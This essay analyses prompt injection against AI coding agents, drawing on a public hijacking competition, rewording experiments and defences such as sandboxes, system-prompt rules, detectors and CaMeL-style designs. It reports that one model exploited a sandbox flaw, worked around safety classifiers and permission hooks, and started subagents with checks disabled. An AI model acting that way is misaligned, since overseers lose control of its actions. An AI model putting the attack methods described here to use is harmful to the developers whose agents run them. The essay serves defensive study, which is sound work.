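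The list of approved domains also needs regular upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own settings. For example, a project may need a new package source or cloud service. OpenAI says that its internal Codex setup allows expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This reduces the upkeep but brings back some of the approval prompts. A longer list also carries more risk, because an approved domain can still accept stolen data if it lets strangers receive uploads.

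Confusing settings add to the burden. In the Cursor forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user reported that the agent kept requesting permission to contact a site on the default list of approved sites. Cursor's staff reproduced the problem and explained that the model had requested general network access because it had no information about which sites were already approved. In another thread, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a user complained that their list of approved commands no longer worked. Staff confirmed that the sandbox replaces the list by design and offered an older terminal tool as a workaround.

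Such frustrations may help explain why most users of coding agents don't run a sandbox, which *SideKernel* (2026) reports based on evidence it calls anecdotal. Cursor says a third of requests on supported systems run in its sandbox. If these reports are roughly right, then for most developers, whether a sandbox is on by default matters more than how strong an optional one is.

Convenience may be the best argument for turning on a sandbox. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands could run freely inside the limits. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures measure interruptions, not attacks prevented, but fewer prompts should leave developers more attention for the ones that remain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this is safe only if the sandbox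 is configured correctly, since its errors no longer produce a prompt.

A virtual machine that contains the whole agent avoids many of these hand-offs, because the editor's helpers, the developer's keys and the rest of the disk can stay outside. Cursor rejected this approach on macOS because virtual machines start too slowly and use too much memory. Anthropic used one for Cowork, its agent for general office work, and found that companies' security software could no longer monitor what was happening inside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

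## Can security rest on the model resisting injection?

Sandboxes break builds, approval prompts wear people out, and vendors keep discovering settings files that they forgot to protect. A model that ignored every planted instruction would make many of these restrictions unnecessary, although it would do nothing about malicious hooks and other attacks that bypass the model. The usual argument against relying on such a model has three premises:

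1. No model resists every injection.
2. An attacker can try many wordings, so a low success rate per attempt gives little protection.
3. One success may cost everything the agent can reach.

Attackers succeeded against every model in the largest test described here. Estimates of the chance that repeated attempts will succeed are less reliable than they look, and the damage from a successful attack depends mostly on how the developer has set up the agent.

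### A competition to hijack 13 models

In March 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the results of a three-week public competition to hijack AI agents. It had designed the competition with several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

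The competition had 41 scenarios, but the published rates exclude four from a trial round. The agent used online tools in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in eight. For the coding scenarios, Gray Swan copied real open-source projects and started each agent partway through a session modelled on real coding work. The attacker could write one piece of text, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. The goal might be to make the agent add a backdoor when it was supposed to fix a bug.

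Attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for tool use and 3.13% for computer use. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the realistic coding sessions resembled what the models had seen in safety training. If so, the lower rate is less reassuring, because an attacker can write something that looks unfamiliar to the model.

They call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers, such as a stranger who posts an issue on GitHub, usually have to guess at both. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off their separate filters, and most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning disabled.

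Some of the rules made the attackers' job harder, though. They had only one turn, so they could not adapt to the agent's response as the live service in Fu and colleagues' tests could. In most scenarios, an attack also counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those were concealed from the user. For data theft, the 16% is arguably more relevant, since telling the user doesn't help much once a key has left the machine.

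### Newer models

All 13 models are now old, and their successors are probably harder to fool. Gray Swan reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model in the competition. Of these, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic later reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and describes that model as the company's most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. These rankings don't show how often attacks still succeed.

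In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, indirect injections succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time against the model's three versions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI also trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, and its direct attacks succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against one version of GPT-5.6, Sol. Indirect attacks were therefore about 75 times as likely to succeed against Sol as direct ones, although the two sets of attacks may not have been equally strong. The indirect rates are averages over OpenAI's test environments, so the rate for coding alone could be higher or lower.

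Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026). The rates for GPT-5.6 and the benchmark ranking of the 5.1 models are therefore only a rough guide to the agents developers now use.

Relying on a model's general capability to protect it from injection would be risky. Across the competition, models' scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success rates (−0.31), and with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable it is.

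### How the attempts add up

If each injection attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
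|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, all scenarios) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.51% (all models, coding) | 22% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, all scenarios) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation is correct, but real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If an agent ignores a planted sentence once, it will probably ignore the same sentence the next time. Attackers also copy the injections that work and drop the rest.

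The competition results suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 had a few real weak points and held up well elsewhere. It faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios should then have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may account for part of the difference.

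VentureBeat reports that in an Anthropic system card from February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough. The card gives separate results for several kinds of agent, so these numbers shouldn't be read as rates for coding agents. But they also show that the formula for independent attempts can greatly overstate what an attacker gains by persisting.

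Successful attacks, however, were fairly reliable. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. The 0.5% average therefore combines a very large number of failed attempts with a few attacks that work about half the time when repeated.

Claude Code and Codex are available to anyone, so an attacker can test hundreds of wordings of an injection on their own machine and plant only the best one. A defender who counts attacks on their own network would see only the planted one. Testing this way has limits, because the vendor runs the model and might notice the pattern, and the attacker's settings may differ from the victim's.

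Attackers can also use one text against many people. If 1,000 agents read the same poisoned page and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is five. Because expected values add, this holds even if the outcomes are not independent. But in that case, most poisoned pages might have no victims while an occasional one has hundreds.

### What a change of wording can do

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, measured how much wording alone can change the result. They gave an agent a secret token that it was allowed to send to only one trusted server, then asked it to summarise a web page. The token was fake, and the agent's tools recorded its attempted actions without carrying them out.

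OpenAI's GPT-4o ignored all ten kinds of openly worded attack, in 20 trials each. Rahman and Kim then rewrote one attack so that sending the token looked like a routine technical step. Two of the rewritten versions succeeded in every trial, although their intended effect was the same as the original's. A developer who had seen only the first results might have concluded that the model was immune.

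They wrote five paraphrases of one of the successful versions. The paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who picked two at random would succeed at least once 82% of the time, and one who picked three would succeed 96% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 52% chance of success, those figures would be 77% and 89%. So an attacker who switches to a new wording after each failure can do slightly better than the formula predicts, while one who keeps repeating a bad wording does much worse.

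Removing the agent's instruction to keep the token confidential made little difference. The rewritten attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with the instruction and 38.1% without it. GPT-4o more likely treated the planted step as part of its task than considered the rule and was persuaded to break it. Ye and colleagues' models similarly mistook planted text for the user's or their own.

Rahman and Kim also wrote 13 entirely new pages built around other excuses for sending the token. None worked in 130 trials, though they had predicted that some would. When they put some of the same excuses into a page that was already known to work, the success rate rose to 25%. Finding a working template was therefore harder than adapting one.

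Similarly, one template in the competition worked, with only small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant contributed all of its variants. It takes skill to find such a template, but anyone can reuse it after it leaks.

The exact rates probably don't apply to any current coding agent, because GPT-4o is an old model and the agent took only one step in a task that involved no code. The experiment is more useful as a warning about tests that use a fixed list of obvious attacks. Such a test can produce an attack success rate of 0% even when the same attacks, reworded, would succeed 100% of the time.

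### What one success costs

A hijacked agent can do only what its permissions and the checks around it allow. In 2025, one successful injection could put everything on a GitHub Copilot user's machine at risk, because a single edit to a settings file turned off all later approval prompts. An attacker could do much less harm through an agent in a virtual machine with one public project, no credentials and no network access. The agent could still add a backdoor, as in the competition's coding scenarios, but the developer would have a chance to find it before publishing the code.

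Developers can't make a model immune to injection or stop strangers from rewording attacks, but they can choose which files, keys and servers the agent can reach. Relying on the model to resist most injections may be reasonable for the agent in the virtual machine. Someone who runs an agent with access to a company's servers needs a better guarantee than an attack success rate of 0.5%.

Limits outside the model can fail too. Anthropic reports that an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. The company's own monitoring also found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, or started subagents with permission checks disabled. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. These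 cases weaken the assumption that an agent will respect a limit it can get around.

### Raising the attacker's cost

People who favour training and filters can fairly reply that few security measures stop every attack. A company doesn't remove its spam filter because some phishing emails get through. If a defence makes an attack take ten times as much work, some attackers will give up or choose another target.

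The competition supports this reply up to a point. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. None of the collected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker couldn't expect an attack developed on a weak model to work on a strong one. However, the 44 collected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

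Finished products may also resist injection better than the models inside them. Rahman and Kim tried their rewritten pages on ChatGPT, and none of the 48 valid trials leaked the token. They could not tell whether a filter, a different model or something else had stopped the attacks, and a sample that small is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%.

Several measured gains come from defences that try to make the model, or a filter around it, recognise an attack. Rahman and Kim tested some of these defences on their rewritten attacks. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested security rules in a coding agent's system prompt, the standing instructions its operator supplies.

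| Defence | What the percentage measures | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule against sending the secret "in any form" | Rewritten attacks that worked on GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
| The same rule without "in any form" | Rewritten attacks that worked on GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| SecAlign, a form of safety training | Rewritten attacks that worked on a small Llama model | 21.2% | 32.5% |
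| SkillShield, one set of rules for all threats | Harmful commands carried out, six models | 67.4% | 43.6% |
| SkillShield, rules for one known threat | Harmful commands carried out, six models | 67.4% | 14.5% |
| Anthropic's safeguards, February 2026 | Attacks that got through by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Both confidentiality rules listed specific ways the agent must not reveal the token, but only the one with the catch-all phrase worked. A developer has no good way to tell in advance which phrase will matter, or whether it will still matter after the next model update.

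SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in a channel reserved for untrusted data. It stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, so Rahman and Kim had set it up correctly, but it didn't stop their rewritten attacks. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and two identical runs of another of their tests differed by about 8 percentage points. Rahman and Kim therefore draw no conclusion from which figure is higher, and the table doesn't show that SecAlign made the model worse.

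A separate detector did much better. Rahman and Kim had a small model decide only whether a page contained an instruction to reveal a secret. It caught all 80 rewritten attacks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. They call this result an upper bound because they told the detector which behaviour to look for and didn't try to hide the attacks from it. Choi and colleagues' filter, which looked for instructions, had caught none of the attacks that planted false facts.

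SkillShield creates its rules in advance from known attacks or recorded failures, then keeps them in the prompt for the whole session. This is convenient for companies that can't retrain a model because they use it through an online service. The rules reduced the average severity of the malware that agents agreed to write from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale. Across 731 ordinary software tasks, the agents refused on safety grounds only 0.14% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents completed those tasks as well as they did without the rules.

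If attempts were independent, SkillShield's general rules would raise the average number of attempts an attacker needs from about 1.5 to 2.3. Rules for one known threat would raise it to about seven, but an operator rarely knows which threat is coming. Prompt space is limited, and Wu and colleagues found that covering more kinds of attack left less detail on each. Their general rules performed about as well as Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model that let through 42.7% of attacks.

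Even these gains may not carry over to prompt injection. Wu and colleagues tested requests that were themselves harmful and did not separate out instructions planted in project files. Many injected requests look like normal development work, so a rule against dangerous commands may not apply to them. Their attackers also didn't adapt to the rules. When a harmful request asked the agent to adopt a persona, SkillShield's general rules lost their advantage in stopping harmful commands.

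Combining several such defences helps less than one might hope, because a message that looks like ordinary project work may fool more than one of them for the same reason. A filter that misses 1% of attacks and a model that obeys 1% would together let through only one attack in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. The safeguards in Anthropic's February card reduced successes by only about a quarter against an attacker who made 200 attempts.

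### Designs that limit a hijacked model

Rahman and Kim found two kinds of defence that did not depend on recognising the attack. An allowlist of destinations blocked every rewritten attack, regardless of how the attacker justified the request. A filter that searched outgoing data for the token was less reliable, because GPT-4o could encode the token in a form the filter didn't recognise. An allowlist can't help when an attacker can receive data through an approved service such as GitHub. So the other approach is to restrict what untrusted text can make the agent do.

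*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper proposes six patterns, some of which suit parts of a coding agent's work.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | A coding task it could suit |
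|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Starting a standard build |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Updating a version number in known files |
| Map-reduce | Separate model instances each read one item and return a restricted answer | Sorting bug reports by topic |
| Dual model | One model uses tools, and another reads outside text but can't use them | Looking up a function in documentation |
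| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any outside text arrives | Running the same check on many projects |
| Context minimisation | The program removes text from the context when the agent no longer needs it | Turning a request into a search, then discarding the request |

These patterns reduce flexibility, which coding agents need more than most other agents do. Debugging is hard to plan in advance. A test fails, the error message names a file, that file depends on a package, and the package's documentation explains what has changed. At each step the agent works out what to do next from text that someone else may have written, so it can't debug this way if that text isn't allowed to influence its next action.

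CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), is a more elaborate design that keeps some of this flexibility. One model turns the user's request into a short program. A second model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks that record against a security policy before each tool call.

Suppose a developer uses such an agent to fix a bug described in a public issue. The planning model might write a program that fetches the issue, uses the reading model to identify the affected file, opens the file, gets a correction and runs the tests. If the issue also contains an instruction to upload the developer's keys, the program won't upload them because it has no step for doing so. The attacker can still name the wrong file or influence the correction. If the fix needs a new package recommended in the issue,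 the program has to install something a stranger chose. The policy can block the installation, which leaves the bug unfixed, or require approval from the developer, who may approve without looking.

Rahman and Kim tested a simplified version, in which one model chose the action without seeing the page, and another read the page without access to the token. None of the 80 trials with rewritten attacks leaked the token. On clean pages, nine of ten summaries still mentioned the main points. Rahman and Kim point out that summarising is a favourable case, because the plan doesn't depend on the page. Choi and colleagues used more varied tasks, and the strict version of CaMeL more than halved the number the agent completed.

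Tracking the source of data is also a problem for coding because almost every file in a project includes something written by an outsider, so a strict policy would treat most of the agent's work as untrusted. The company could mark its own code as trusted, but a file would lose that mark as soon as the agent edited it in response to a public issue. CaMeL's approach seems better suited to a coding agent's peripheral tasks, such as web searches and issue triage, than to its main cycle of editing and testing.

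Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in a session, unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place. The three properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property is broader because it includes changes such as deleting a database, where no data leaves the machine.

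Coding agents normally have all three properties. Without untrusted input, an agent couldn't read public issues, unfamiliar packages or web pages. Without the ability to change things, it could explain code but not fix it. Access to secrets is usually the easiest to give up, provided the tests can run with dummy credentials, but the agent then can't deploy the software or investigate a fault in the live system.

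Limiting an agent to two properties doesn't make it safe, since it can still write a backdoor even if it has no secrets. Meta's fallback is human supervision, which depends on people reading approval prompts that they usually just accept.

A developer can sometimes split the work so that no single session has all three properties. One session, without credentials, reads the public issue and writes a fix. A later session, with credentials, tests the fix against the company's systems and deploys it. The later session must not read the issue, and it must also treat the fix as untrusted, because the attacker may have influenced the code and left instructions in its comments.
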